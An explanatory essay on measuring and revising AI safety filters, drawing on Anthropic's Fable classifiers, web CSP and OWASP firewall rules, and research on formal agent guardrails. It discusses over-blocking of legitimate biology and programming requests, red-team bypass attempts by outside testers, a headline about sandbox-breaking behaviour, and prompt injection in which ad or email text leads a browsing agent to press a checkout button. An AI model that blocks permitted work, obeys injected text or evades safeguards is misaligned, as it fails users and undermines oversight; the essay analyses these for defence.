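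By then, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so each remaining false block probably cost the user less.

Anthropic reported that the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Total fallbacks would have fallen by less, for instance by about 43% if biology had caused half of them. A programmer who never asked about biology would have noticed no difference.

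A fallback can disappear because the filter has stopped making a mistake or because it has started to miss something it should catch. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, where "dual-use" means it could serve good or bad ends. It didn't give a miss rate for either the old classifier or the new one.

Even so, we can use the 85% figure to judge the filter at launch. If the new classifier still catches every harmful or dual-use request that the old one caught, those requests are all among the 15% of fallbacks that remain. At least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were then for questions that Anthropic is now happy for Fable 5 to answer. If the share was lower, some of the reduction comes from new false allows.

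Anthropic later described the same result differently. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next model, says the biology filters fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose there were 1,000 biology fallbacks, 600 from elementary questions and 400 from research. Cutting all of them by 85% would leave 150. Cutting only the elementary ones by 85% would leave 490, made up of 90 elementary and 400 research fallbacks. Both descriptions can be accurate only if elementary questions caused nearly all the fallbacks, or if the other biology fallbacks fell just as sharply.

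### Fable 5.1 and the new rule on vulnerabilities

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. The new policy allows vulnerability searches only in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic kept the block on searching compiled programs because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Users still can't develop exploits with the model.

Anthropic announced that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before", and acknowledged that the policy change was partly responsible. In the same announcement, it told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. These are different measures, because interventions include correct blocks as well as false ones.

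The size of the fall in false blocks also depends on which version of Fable 5 is the baseline. Anthropic's announcement compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably means the July version, while the system card compares it with Fable 5 at launch. The July classifier had added false blocks, so part of a 60% fall from July would only reverse that increase.

An invented example shows why a policy change and a better classifier have to be counted separately. Suppose the old version of a filter blocked 1,000 requests, and the developer runs the new version on the same traffic:

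| Type of request | Blocked by the old version | Blocked by the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities in source code | 400 | 0 |
| Ordinary programming | 400 | 200 |
| Attacks that both policies prohibit | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 |

The number of blocks has fallen by 60%. Of the 600 that disappeared, 400 were for work the new policy permits, and only 200 were for ordinary programming the old classifier had misjudged.

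The fall in false blocks depends on which policy we use to label the requests. Under the old policy, the blocks on vulnerability searches were correct, so false blocks fell by 50%, from 400 to 200, but the new version added 400 false allows. Under the new policy, the old version's blocks on those searches were all mistakes, so false blocks fell by 75%, from 800 to 200. A developer could honestly report an improvement of 50%, 60% or 75% from the same traffic.

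The two changes carry different risks. In permitting vulnerability searches, Anthropic judged that they help defenders more than attackers. If that judgment is wrong, attackers will benefit even when the classifier applies the policy perfectly. Improving the classifier requires no such judgment, because a better classifier makes fewer mistakes under either policy. Lowering the safety margin reduces false blocks but increases false allows. A developer can separate these effects by labelling one sample of requests under both policies, then reporting false blocks and false allows for each version of the filter under each set of labels.

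Anthropic published separate tests of several of these things in the system card for Fable 5.1. The classifiers scored at or near 100% on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests. On programming work that a language model had labelled as purely defensive, they blocked much less than Fable 5's filters but more than Claude Opus 5's. Against an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls per attempt, Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. These results are much more informative than the 60% figure because they show fewer blocks on defensive work without an obvious loss of resistance to attack. However, the test of harmful requests is now too easy to be of much use, because it can't show whether the next version is better.

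The policy also affects how many failures outside testers find. One tester, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic rejected one because it consisted of finding and patching a vulnerability, which the policy now allowed, and concluded that the other ten also involved permitted requests. Four of the sessions ended with a working exploit, though Fable 5.1 hadn't produced any of the exploits alone. Another tester, Gray Swan, got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to demonstrate them, which the policy also permits. Much the same kind of output had been enough to get the model suspended in June, but by September it no longer counted as a bypass.

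That may well be the right policy. Moussouris had argued for something similar in June, and Anthropic's tests had shown that weaker models could do the same work. But comparing the two models' jailbreak counts would be misleading unless both counts used the same scoring rules.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so their benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much the remaining false blocks reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When Fable's filters intervened, Opus 4.8 finished the task. paddo attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity filters that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of the gap could be chance, but this comparison is better than comparing Fable 5 in June with Fable 5 in July, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can do the same tasks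 at the same time.

### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released the current version, Fable 5.2, on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's chat app, Claude Code and Cowork (its tool for office work). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

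We can use these figures to estimate what Fable 5.1 had been blocking. If c is the share of its blocks that concerned cybersecurity, and nearly all the rest concerned biology, then

60c + 40(1 − c) = 55, so c = 0.75

About three-quarters of the blocks were therefore for cybersecurity, though the published percentages are rounded. This suggests that programmers now run into the filters more often than people with medical questions do.

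The two 60% reductions in cybersecurity don't show that Fable 5.2 blocks only 16% as much as Fable 5 did (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), because the September figure measures interventions per session in Claude Code and the November figure measures blocks across three products.

Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's. The filters still block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. These categories were also off limits in Fable 5.1, so much of the improvement probably came from the classifier or its threshold rather than a more permissive policy, although the number of blocks can't confirm that. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

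People whose work falls in the blocked categories now have another option. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2 through its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A virologist would probably benefit more from their employer joining one of these programmes than from another improvement to the classifier, because the public filter is meant to block virology research.

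## What do web security policies teach about testing and revising filters?

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 were hard to check because only the company had the traffic behind them. Web security has a longer and more public record of testing and revising filters. Websites use two mechanisms that resemble AI filters. One is a list of permitted sources, which the visitor's browser enforces exactly. The other is a set of patterns used to guess whether a request is an attack. Engineers test and revise both with methods that a school could copy for its tutor, although some of those methods work only when a rule always means the same thing.

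### A list that the browser enforces

Suppose the school's chemistry site lets students post comments, and one student includes a small program, or script, in a comment. If the site doesn't neutralise the script, it will run in the browser of everyone who opens the page, as though the school had written it. The script could then read other students' messages or post in their names. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting, or XSS.

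Content Security Policy (CSP) is a second line of defence for sites that make this mistake. The site sends a policy along with each page, and the browser refuses to load or run anything the policy doesn't permit. A short policy might look like this:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; script-src 'self' charts.example; report-to csp-reports
```

The first part lets the page load images, fonts and other material only from the school's own site. The second lets it run scripts from the school's site and from charts.example, which draws graphs. The list doesn't include inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, so the browser won't run the one in the student's comment. The third part sets where the browser should send reports.

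The policy is an allowlist that requires no interpretation. The browser compares the source of each script with the list, and any two browsers that support the same version of the standard will produce the same result.

The school may still have forgotten about a legitimate inline script, such as a timetable that somebody pasted into the page years ago. To find out, it can first send the policy under the name `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only`. The browser then reports violations without blocking anything, as MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header* explains. (MDN is a reference site for web developers.) This is the web's equivalent of shadow mode. In the format shown in MDN's *Content-Security-Policy*, the report about the timetable would include these fields:

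```
"disposition": "report"
"effectiveDirective": "script-src-elem"
"blockedURL": "inline"
"lineNumber": 121
"columnNumber": 39
```

An engineer can see that an inline script on line 121 broke the rule about scripts, and that the browser reported it without blocking it. (If the browser had blocked the script, the first field would be "enforce".) The engineer moves the timetable into a file on the school's server, waits for the reports to stop and removes "-Report-Only" from the policy's name. Google's guide on web.dev recommends this order, after testing on the developer's own computer and on a trial copy of the site. A site can also send both headers at once, so the browser enforces the old policy while reporting violations of a stricter one.

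### Why most policies gave no real protection

Report-only mode shows what a new policy would break, but not which attacks it would fail to stop. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) investigated how many policies would stop XSS. They searched about 106 billion pages that Google had crawled over 20 days and found CSP on roughly 1.7 million hosts, or individual site names. Many hosts shared a policy. For instance, more than 600,000 hosts for small shops on Alibaba used the same one. Removing duplicates left 26,011 different policies.

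Because each policy has an exact meaning, a program could look for weaknesses without attacking the sites. It checked whether a policy allowed all inline scripts, allowed scripts from anywhere, or failed to restrict plug-ins such as Flash. It also checked whether the policy trusted a host with content an attacker could misuse to run a script.

| Policies | Number | Share an attacker could bypass |
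|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| Enforced and meant to stop XSS | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| Enforced, meant to stop XSS, and without an obviously unsafe setting | 2,437 | 51.05% |

The middle row is the fairest measure, because the first row includes policies in report-only mode and policies with other purposes. Only 1,193 of the 22,425 policies in the middle row passed every check. The number of sound policies was probably even lower, since the program searched for only some kinds of unsafe content.

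Of the hosts that used CSP, 99.34% got no benefit against XSS. This is even worse than the result from counting policies, probably because a few weak policies came with popular shop software. CSP matters only once attackers have found a mistake that lets them put a script into a page, so the figure doesn't mean that they could take over all these sites.

The most common weakness was a setting called `unsafe-inline`, which appeared without a safeguard in 87.63% of the policies meant to stop XSS. It allows all inline scripts, including the one in the student's comment. Weichselbaum and colleagues suggest that many sites needed it to avoid rewriting large parts of their code. Report-only mode may encourage developers to use the setting, because someone who gets hundreds of reports can stop them by adding this one keyword instead of repairing every script.

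Long allowlists were also weak. The median policy trusted 12 hosts, and the program could bypass 94.8% of policies with lists of that length. Of the 15 hosts that sites most often trusted for scripts, 14 had unsafe content. Their owners usually had no reason to fix this content, because it was harmless until someone else's policy trusted the host.

An entry can also become unsafe after it is added to the list. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues traced how 10,000 popular sites used CSP and found that expired or mistyped domains can undermine lists that look secure. Willison's *12 posts tagged “content-security-policy”* describes a 2025 case in which Salesforce's AI agent could leak customer data because its policy still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. The browser had enforced the policy as written, so better enforcement wouldn't have helped. Salesforce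 then audited and corrected the list.

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that sites should stop trusting hosts and start marking individual scripts. For each page view, the site generates a random number called a nonce and puts it both in the policy and on every script that the site itself added:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-{RANDOM}' 'strict-dynamic'; object-src 'none'; base-uri 'none'
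```

The browser runs a script only if it has the right number, called a nonce. The student who posted the comment can't guess the number, which changes with every page view. The `strict-dynamic` setting lets a trusted script load others, so the school doesn't have to list everything its graph software depends on. A nonce doesn't stop every injection, so web.dev advises developers to review their code for the ones it misses.

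Sites have been slow to switch. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of its 2025 survey of the web, found CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. About 20% of the policies that restricted scripts used nonces, compared with under 1% in the 2016 study, but 92% contained `unsafe-inline`. The 92% figure overstates the problem a little because modern browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` when the policy has a nonce, but at least 72% of the policies must have had `unsafe-inline` without one.

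Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found a similar level of adoption in June 2026, with CSP on 20.8% of popular sites (170,057 of 819,002). It reports `unsafe-inline` in only 46.8% of policies, probably because it counts all policies, including many that don't restrict scripts. The company sells CSP reporting, so it has an interest in showing that sites need help with their policies.

A site that finishes adopting CSP may benefit a great deal. According to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting*, XSS accounted for 30% of Google's rewards for reported vulnerabilities in 2018 and 4.1% in 2023, after Google had moved to CSP. Other defences may have contributed, and the share would also have fallen if Google had started paying more for other kinds of flaw.

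### Scoring a request

A web application firewall checks requests before they reach a website, and can also check the site's responses. It looks for patterns that often appear in attacks. The software-security group OWASP hosts a free collection of such patterns called the Core Rule Set (CRS). The *CRS Documentation* describes the set's purpose as generic attack detection with as few false alarms as possible.

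One of its rules, number 941320, looks for HTML tags, the codes that format a web page. An attacker can use tags to insert a script, but a blogger can also use them to make a heading. The firewall therefore doesn't have to treat every match as decisive. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains that each match adds points according to the rule's severity:

| Severity | Points |
|---|---|
| Critical | 5 |
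| Error | 4 |
| Warning | 3 |
| Notice | 2 |

Once all the rules for requests have run, the firewall blocks the request if the total is at least 5. It scores the response separately, with a threshold of 4. At these default thresholds, one warning doesn't block a request, but a warning plus a notice (3 + 2 = 5) does, and so does a single critical match.

The paranoia level, from 1 to 4, controls which rules run. Level 1 rules should rarely cause false alarms, and each higher level adds stricter rules. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes level 1 as suitable for any website and compares level 3 to the security of an online bank. Level 4 flags a lot of legitimate traffic, and tuning it can take weeks.

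In an example from OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning*, a blogger submits the heading `<h1>Welcome To My Blog</h1>`. The blogging software already handles tags safely, but the firewall has no information about that. Rule 941320 is critical and belongs to level 2. If no other rule matches, the result depends on the settings:

| Settings | Points that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, threshold 5 | 0, because the rule doesn't run | Allowed |
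| Level 2, threshold 5 | 5 | Blocked |
| Level 2, threshold 10 | 5 | Allowed |
| Level 2 runs but only level 1 counts, threshold 5 | 0, but the log records the match | Allowed |
| Level 2, threshold 5, with an exclusion for blog posts | 0 | Allowed |

Raising the threshold to 10 helps the blogger but also weakens protection against unrelated attacks. More than 50 rules cover database attacks, so a real one can easily score 15 or 20, and the firewall will still block it. But if only one rule covers some rarer attack, that attack will never score more than 5, and a threshold of 10 will always let it through. Similarly, if an AI classifier tends to score one kind of prohibited request just above the threshold, raising the threshold slightly to reduce false blocks could let nearly all requests of that kind through.

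An administrator can test the stricter rules in level 2 by running them without counting their points. This shows which legitimate requests the rules match, so the administrator can add exclusions before letting the rules block anything.

### Exclusions, upgrades and regression tests

An exclusion for blog posts stops the firewall from applying rule 941320 to the field that contains the post, while the rule still checks every other field. An administrator could instead turn the rule off for the whole site, but that would remove its protection where nobody has a reason to write HTML. OWASP CRS strongly discourages editing the rule itself, because the next update would overwrite the change.

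Sometimes the rule itself is too broad. A rule that looks for "sh", the name of a program that runs commands, would match a lot of ordinary text. OWASP suggests looking for a more specific pattern, such as "/bin/sh", so the rule can stay at its original paranoia level. If an important rule causes only a few false alarms, the project may leave it alone and document the problem.

Replacing the whole rule set with a new version takes more preparation. OWASP CRS (2026) recommends sending a copy of the traffic to a second firewall that runs version 4 in detection mode, which only records matches, while version 3 keeps blocking attacks. An add-on can also run both versions in one firewall and log their verdicts for comparison. The trial should last one to two weeks, or until it has included peak traffic and every critical task. Administrators have to test rarely used pages by hand.

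They then add exclusions for legitimate requests, check that the new version still detects known attacks, and let it start blocking. They should keep extra logs for the first week. The comparison matters even for a site that keeps its old settings, because version 4 moved some rules from level 3 to level 2. Some rules also have new numbers, so an old exclusion may no longer refer to the right rule. If nobody remembers why many of the exclusions exist, the guide suggests starting over without them.

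The project also promises that after the upgrade, its long-term version will receive security fixes but no new rules or changes of paranoia level, so most exclusions should keep working. Companies that rent AI classifiers would benefit from a similar promise.

Since version 3.0, the project has required tests for all new rules and most changes to old ones, according to OWASP CRS (2017). It asks contributors to write positive tests, which should trigger the rule, and negative tests, which shouldn't (OWASP CRS, *Testing the Rule Set*). It files each test under its rule's number and runs the suite automatically, with a program that sends the test requests and checks the results. Some tests can fail on a different version of the firewall software, so even exact patterns need a record of the software that applies them.

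Testing can also lead the project to reject a change. Michela (2025), in *False Negatives, False Positives*, investigated a report that thousands of requests containing database queries had got through. She wrote two narrow rules that caught every request she tried. Christian Folini, an experienced member, then tested an extension of four existing rules, which raised detection to 82% but caused new false alarms. The team decided to change nothing for now, partly because the queries seemed to be random garbage that couldn't have done any harm.

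The CRS project generally prefers false blocks to missed attacks, so its decision shows that a missed attack doesn't automatically justify a new rule. Anthropic accepted more false blocks to stop the bypass Amazon had reported, but Anthropic was under far more pressure.

### What carries over to filters written in prose

| | CSP | Core Rule Set | Filter with a prose policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meaning of a rule** | A public standard defines it | The pattern defines what matches, but a match may not be an attack | A classifier or language model has to interpret it |
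| **Running the same check again** | Same verdict | Same score | The verdict may change |
| **Reporting** | The blocked item and the rule it broke | The rule number and the matching text | A score, or an explanation that may be wrong |
| **Exceptions** | Permit another source or mark a script | Exempt one field from one rule | Write another sentence to interpret |
| **Versioning** | The policy and the browser's support for it | Rules, settings, exclusions and firewall software | Policy text, classifier, template, threshold and settings |
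| **Who enforces the policy** | The visitor's browser | Usually the site's own firewall | Usually the AI developer or its customer |

The Core Rule Set is more like a plain-language filter than CSP is, because an attack, like a dangerous request, has no exact definition. But its rules are much easier to predict than prose. An engineer who reads rule 941320 can work out that it will match the next blogger's heading too. If the tutor's filter blocks one question about hydrogen as "dangerous", nobody can be sure what it will do with the next. The school also can't find the weak sentences in its policy by running a simple program over the text, the way Weichselbaum and colleagues checked 26,011 CSP policies, so it has to run the filter on examples.

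Regression tests are still worth copying. For Rule 3, the school could write one request for help buying a restricted chemical and one for an explanation of why the law restricts it. If the school filed the tests by rule, it would also see which rules have no test. The school should judge each result by the verdict, not by the rule the model cites.

The standard for passing has to be different, however. An exact pattern that passes a test today will pass it tomorrow if nothing changes. Suppose the tutor's filter gets each of 400 tests right 99.5% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it passes them all in one run is

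0.995^400 ≈ 13%

A school that required a perfect run would usually reject this filter, or might rerun the tests until the filter passed by chance. It would do better to set a minimum pass rate in advance and run each test several times. It could still require the right verdict every time on a few tests where a single mistake could be serious.

Trial runs are useful for AI filters too, but CSP's history shows that they can lead to overly broad exceptions. If the teacher keeps adding exceptions until the complaints stop, the policy may end up allowing "anything educational", which would be its equivalent of `unsafe-inline`. The school should therefore rerun its tests of prohibited requests every time it relaxes the policy.

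Detailed reports also create a privacy problem. OWASP CRS gives the example of a user whose password looks like a computer command. Each time the user logs in, the firewall raises a false alarm and writes the password to its log. The tutor's logs could contain students' questions about their health or families, so the school should limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them.

Exceptions carry over less well to plain-language filters. Exempting blog posts from rule 941320 has no effect on any other field or rule. The teacher's exception for classroom experiments gives the model one more sentence to apply, and tests by Weng and colleagues showed that just moving an exception can flip verdicts. The school can get similar precision only for conditions that ordinary software can check, such as whether a student has logged in from a classroom computer.

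It also matters who enforces a policy. CSP runs in the browser of the person it protects, who normally has no reason to interfere with it. An AI filter, like a firewall, often checks requests from someone trying to get past it. Several companies build browsers to a public standard, so a site owner can point to the standard to show that a browser has made a mistake. With AI filters, the same company often writes the policy, trains the classifier and decides which verdicts count as errors.

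### The case against filtering injected text

Copying web filters may be the wrong way to stop prompt injection. In this attack, someone puts instructions into text that an AI system will read, such as an email, and the system follows them. People often propose adding a filter that detects these instructions. Willison (2022) argues in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* that this repeats a mistake from the early 2000s, when web forums tried to prevent cross-site scripting (XSS) by deleting anything that looked like an HTML tag. People could then no longer use the forums to discuss HTML. A translation service with an injection filter would likewise refuse to translate an article about prompt injection.

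Willison also argues that stopping 99% of attacks isn't enough, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Attacks on databases have a much better solution. The website's software can pass the user's text to the database strictly as data, so the database never runs it as a command. If a developer forgets to do this, the fix is obvious and certain to work, whereas nobody can be sure that a fix to an AI filter has removed the weakness.

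Willison therefore wants language models to keep instructions and untrusted text separate. Many models now accept the developer's instructions in a separate system prompt, but Willison added in 2024 that this hadn't proved fully reliable. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar lesson from programs that confuse data with code in a computer's memory. Decades of attempts to protect such programs had little success, and the lasting solution was to use programming languages that rule out the error.

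This is a strong argument about prompt injection, but it doesn't apply to most of what the tutor's filter does. An injected instruction causes harm because the system treats someone else's text as a command. A student who asks for help buying a restricted chemical is allowed to give the tutor commands. The problem is what the answer would contain, so separating instructions from data wouldn't make it safer.

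Displaying HTML tags as ordinary text let the web forum's members discuss HTML safely, but they could still post threats, so a moderator had to decide which posts to remove. Some harms depend on what a text means, and changing the software's structure can't remove the need to judge that meaning. A developer could leave out the dangerous capability, but a chemistry tutor would be useless without knowledge of chemistry.

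Willison accepts that preventing 95% of attacks may be good enough for some applications. This seems right for a filter when an attacker needs many answers and each takes effort to get. His objection is much more serious when a single successful attack could cause great harm, for example when an AI agent can spend the user's money.

### When an agent reads the whole page

AI agents that browse the web can use a person's logged-in accounts, so prompt injection can do more damage through them than through a chatbot. Browsers already have a strong protection between websites called the same-origin policy, which prevents code from one origin from reading or controlling content from another. An origin is roughly one website, identified by its name and connection details. For example, an advertisement in its own frame on a shopping page can't read the card number that a customer types next to it.

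Iqbal (2026) explains in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that this protection stops working when an agent reads the page as one text. The agent gives its language model a text version or a screenshot of the page, in which the advertisement and the shop's checkout button appear side by side. The model can't reliably tell who wrote what. If words in the advertisement lead the model to press the button, the browser treats the click as the customer's. Removing code from the advertisement doesn't help, because the instruction is in plain language.

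Iqbal's proposed solution, INTACT, tracks who created or changed each element of a page and what that element can do. A link can open another page, for example, but an ordinary heading can't do anything. The browser's own records aren't good enough for this, because if an advertiser's script writes text directly into the shop's page, the browser attributes the text to the shop. On 1,270 real pages, it misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements this way.

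INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, with a record of the steps planned so far but no text from other elements. Ordinary software ties each proposed action to the element the model has just read. The advertisement can still mislead the model about the advertisement itself, but it can't make the model press the checkout button. The software also rejects actions that an element doesn't support and asks the user before acting on third-party content.

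Iqbal tested this on 1,091 real pages with attacks added. INTACT's planner let through 12.8% of the attacks, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. The attacks that got through INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's permission. Reading elements separately disrupted 3.7% of tasks and made the agent slower, though Iqbal expects running checks in parallel could remove most of the delay.

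These results suggest that restoring the boundaries works much better than relying on the model to ignore bad instructions, but the remaining attacks depend on a user who may approve requests without reading them. INTACT also treats whatever the site delivers as trusted, so a hostile review stored on the shop's own server would count as the shop's content, although the model would still read it separately from the checkout button. The test did not include attacks that span several pages.

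Iqbal designed INTACT to work without help from websites, citing their slow and incomplete adoption of CSP. It doesn't have to recognise malicious text either, which avoids Willison's objection. But it can't replace the tutor's filter. If a student asked an agent to buy a restricted chemical, the agent could respect the boundaries between websites with every click, and only a check on the student's request would stop the purchase.

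## Which rules could be written formally instead?

Developers can rewrite some prose rules as formal ones, especially rules about what an agent does. If the agent orders from the school's supplier, for example, every order contains a product number, and ordinary software can compare that number with a list of restricted chemicals without interpreting what the student wrote. The same product number gets the same answer every time, just as a browser applies a Content Security Policy the same way every time.

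### Conditions on an action

Take the rule "Refunds above $100 need a manager's approval", written for a shop's customer-service agent. The agent issues refunds by calling a tool, which is a function in the shop's software, and it has to supply the order and the amount. The rule becomes a condition on that call:

```
allow issue_refund(order, amount)
  only if amount <= 100
       or manager_approved(order, amount)
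```

The shop's software checks the condition before any payment is made. It looks up the approval in the shop's records, so a customer can't get paid just by convincing the agent that a manager agreed.

Even this rule needed some interpretation. Two $60 refunds on the same order both pass, so if the author meant a limit of $100 per order, the condition has to add up earlier refunds. But somebody only has to settle what the limit means once.

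A program can't check the rule "Do not give dangerous chemistry help" by looking up an amount or an approval. It could search the tutor's text for the names of dangerous substances, but it would then block safety advice about them and miss much of what the teacher wants to stop.

Formal rules can also require an action. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a car assistant that, when it turns on the air conditioning, must close any window open more than 20%. If the windows are open 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the software determines that the assistant must close the first two.

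### How many rules fit this form?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks for AI agents. Only seven included requirements concrete enough to verify, and 49 included no requirements at all. The researchers also examined the policies for an airline agent, a car assistant and a medical-records agent. They judged that ordinary code, which they call a symbolic guardrail, could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%). For 88 of the 93, a simple check was enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it.

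The 74% is probably too high for policies in general. Hong and colleagues chose the airline and car policies because their rules were verifiable, and asked language models to write the medical policy with verifiable rules. Even so, the share was only 34 of 57 for the medical policy, compared with 17 of 18 for the car policy.

The requirements that code couldn't enforce concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could block the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that, but it's a different rule, and the tool would stay blocked for a customer who writes "you owe me for the hotel".

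The researchers also ran the agents with and without guardrails. In both cases the agent had the full policy in its prompt.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
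| Medical records, GPT-5, general web tools | 39% | 64% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, specific tools | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to get the medical agent to break a rule, it did so in 62% of runs with the specific tools and 78% with the general ones. With guardrails, the rate was zero in every test, but only because the guardrails block any action that breaks one of these rules.

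The rates without guardrails are somewhat inflated because Hong and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply the information needed for a check, even if its action was harmless. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are also old models now, and the drop from 52% for GPT-4o to 20% for GPT-5 suggests that current models would do better. A company that must prevent every improper refund would still want the check.

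Agents completed more tasks with guardrails in every comparison. The gains for the car and for the medical agent with specific tools are statistically significant, but the airline gains are too small to rely on (GPT-5 completed only one more of the 50 tasks). Completion probably rose because a blocked agent gets an error message naming the rule it broke and can try something else.

### VEPA: a formal policy that learns from feedback

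Hong and colleagues wrote their guardrails by hand from a fixed policy. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with no rules and builds a formal policy from reports of right and wrong verdicts.

Suppose an agent is about to email a confidential file to someone outside the company. A language model first converts the event into a record with fixed fields, including the action, the data, the recipient and the authorisation. Each field takes a value from a fixed list, or "unknown". A rule pairs conditions on these fields with a verdict, such as "if the data is confidential and the recipient is external, refuse".

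After each batch of events, the system receives the correct verdicts for some of them. It separates the cases that the current policy got wrong or didn't cover from those it got right. A language model then proposes a patch, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.

Next, a verifier, an ordinary program, checks the patched policy. Every rule must use fields and values that exist, and no event may match two rules with opposite verdicts. For example, if the model proposes a rule that allows all emails to auditors, the verifier finds that this rule would allow sending a confidential file to an external auditor while another rule would block it. It rejects the patch and returns that case to the model. The system tries up to 30 patches per update. It gives each valid policy one score for how many failures it repairs and another for how many correct verdicts it preserves, then keeps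 the policy whose lower score is highest.

A rule that passes still has no effect until enough reports support it. VEPA requires at least an even chance that the rule's error rate is 5% or lower, which takes 13 supporting reports if none contradict the rule and about 32 if one does. This standard is fairly weak, because a rule that barely meets it is as likely as not to have an error rate above 5%. Requiring 95% confidence would take 58 supporting reports with none contradicting the rule. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the system also counts the reports the model used to write the rule, which makes the rule look better than it is.

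Once active, a rule decides every event it covers. If no active rule applies, the formal policy abstains, and a language model can judge the event instead. The language model can't overturn a formal rule's decision.

Nguyen and colleagues compared VEPA with LiSA and AGrail, which keep their rules in natural language. The table gives results on a mixture of three benchmarks:

| Filter | F1 | F1 with 10% of reports wrong | Correct verdicts that later became wrong |
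|---|---|---|---|
| AGrail | 0.78 | 0.77 | 7.5% |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 0.76 | 8.5% |
| VEPA | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.8% |

The F1 scores cover only events for which VEPA had an active rule. In tests on each benchmark separately, these made up 80% to 89% of events by the end. All the filters were scored on the same events, but VEPA activates rules only where they have a good record, so the selection may favour it. VEPA still came first in a separate test on all events, in which a language model judged those without an active rule. Miculicich also worked on LiSA, so it is less likely that LiSA was tested carelessly.

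The formal format alone doesn't explain the lead. RIPPER, a rule-learning program from 1995, used the same records and scored 0.79, about the same as LiSA, and 12.7% of RIPPER's correct verdicts later became wrong. Removing VEPA's verifier hurt performance more than removing any other part the researchers tested.

VEPA's guarantees cover only what happens after the language model has filled in the record. If the model misreads an outside address as an internal one, the software will apply the wrong rule, even though it is working correctly. The record's fields are also fixed in advance, so the system can't learn a rule about anything they don't describe.

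### Enforcing a rule exactly and getting the rule right

Every formal verdict in VEPA's tests followed its rules exactly, but the F1 score was 0.86, which means many verdicts were still wrong. A system can enforce an incorrect rule exactly, so testing enforcement shows little about whether the rule is correct, and vice versa.

In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) used a language model and a compiler to turn 714 sentences about who may do what in a computer system into formal rules. They then sent 390 requests to the software that enforces such rules, and every answer matched the one they had worked out from the formal rules. But when they compared the rules with the original sentences, they found that 31 sentences had been translated with a serious error.

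The enforcement software also couldn't check conditions such as whether registration had closed, so in the basic version, 98 of 715 permissions applied all the time. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter version, which withholds those permissions and leaves the application to check the conditions.

Now suppose the shop's policy has an exception: "Refunds above $100 need a manager's approval. Smaller refunds don't, except when the customer has already had a refund this month." A model translates this into the condition shown earlier and drops the exception. The shop then verifies the result:

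| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule compiles and uses only fields that exist | Pass |
| It doesn't conflict with another rule | Pass |
| $80 refund, no approval | Allowed, as expected |
| $150 refund, no approval | Refused, as expected |
| $150 refund, manager approved | Allowed, as expected |

The rule allows a customer to get a second $80 refund in a month, which its author wanted to prevent, but nobody tested that case. If software generates the tests from the same faulty translation, they won't include it.

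This example is made up, but real translations fail in the same way. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) describe rules that compile without errors but apply to any nurse, where the original policy said "the assigned nurse". When they asked Claude to translate policies in a single step, it left out the condition in three of the five about people's own records. A longer process that checked for such phrases left out none, though five policies are too few to show how reliable it is.

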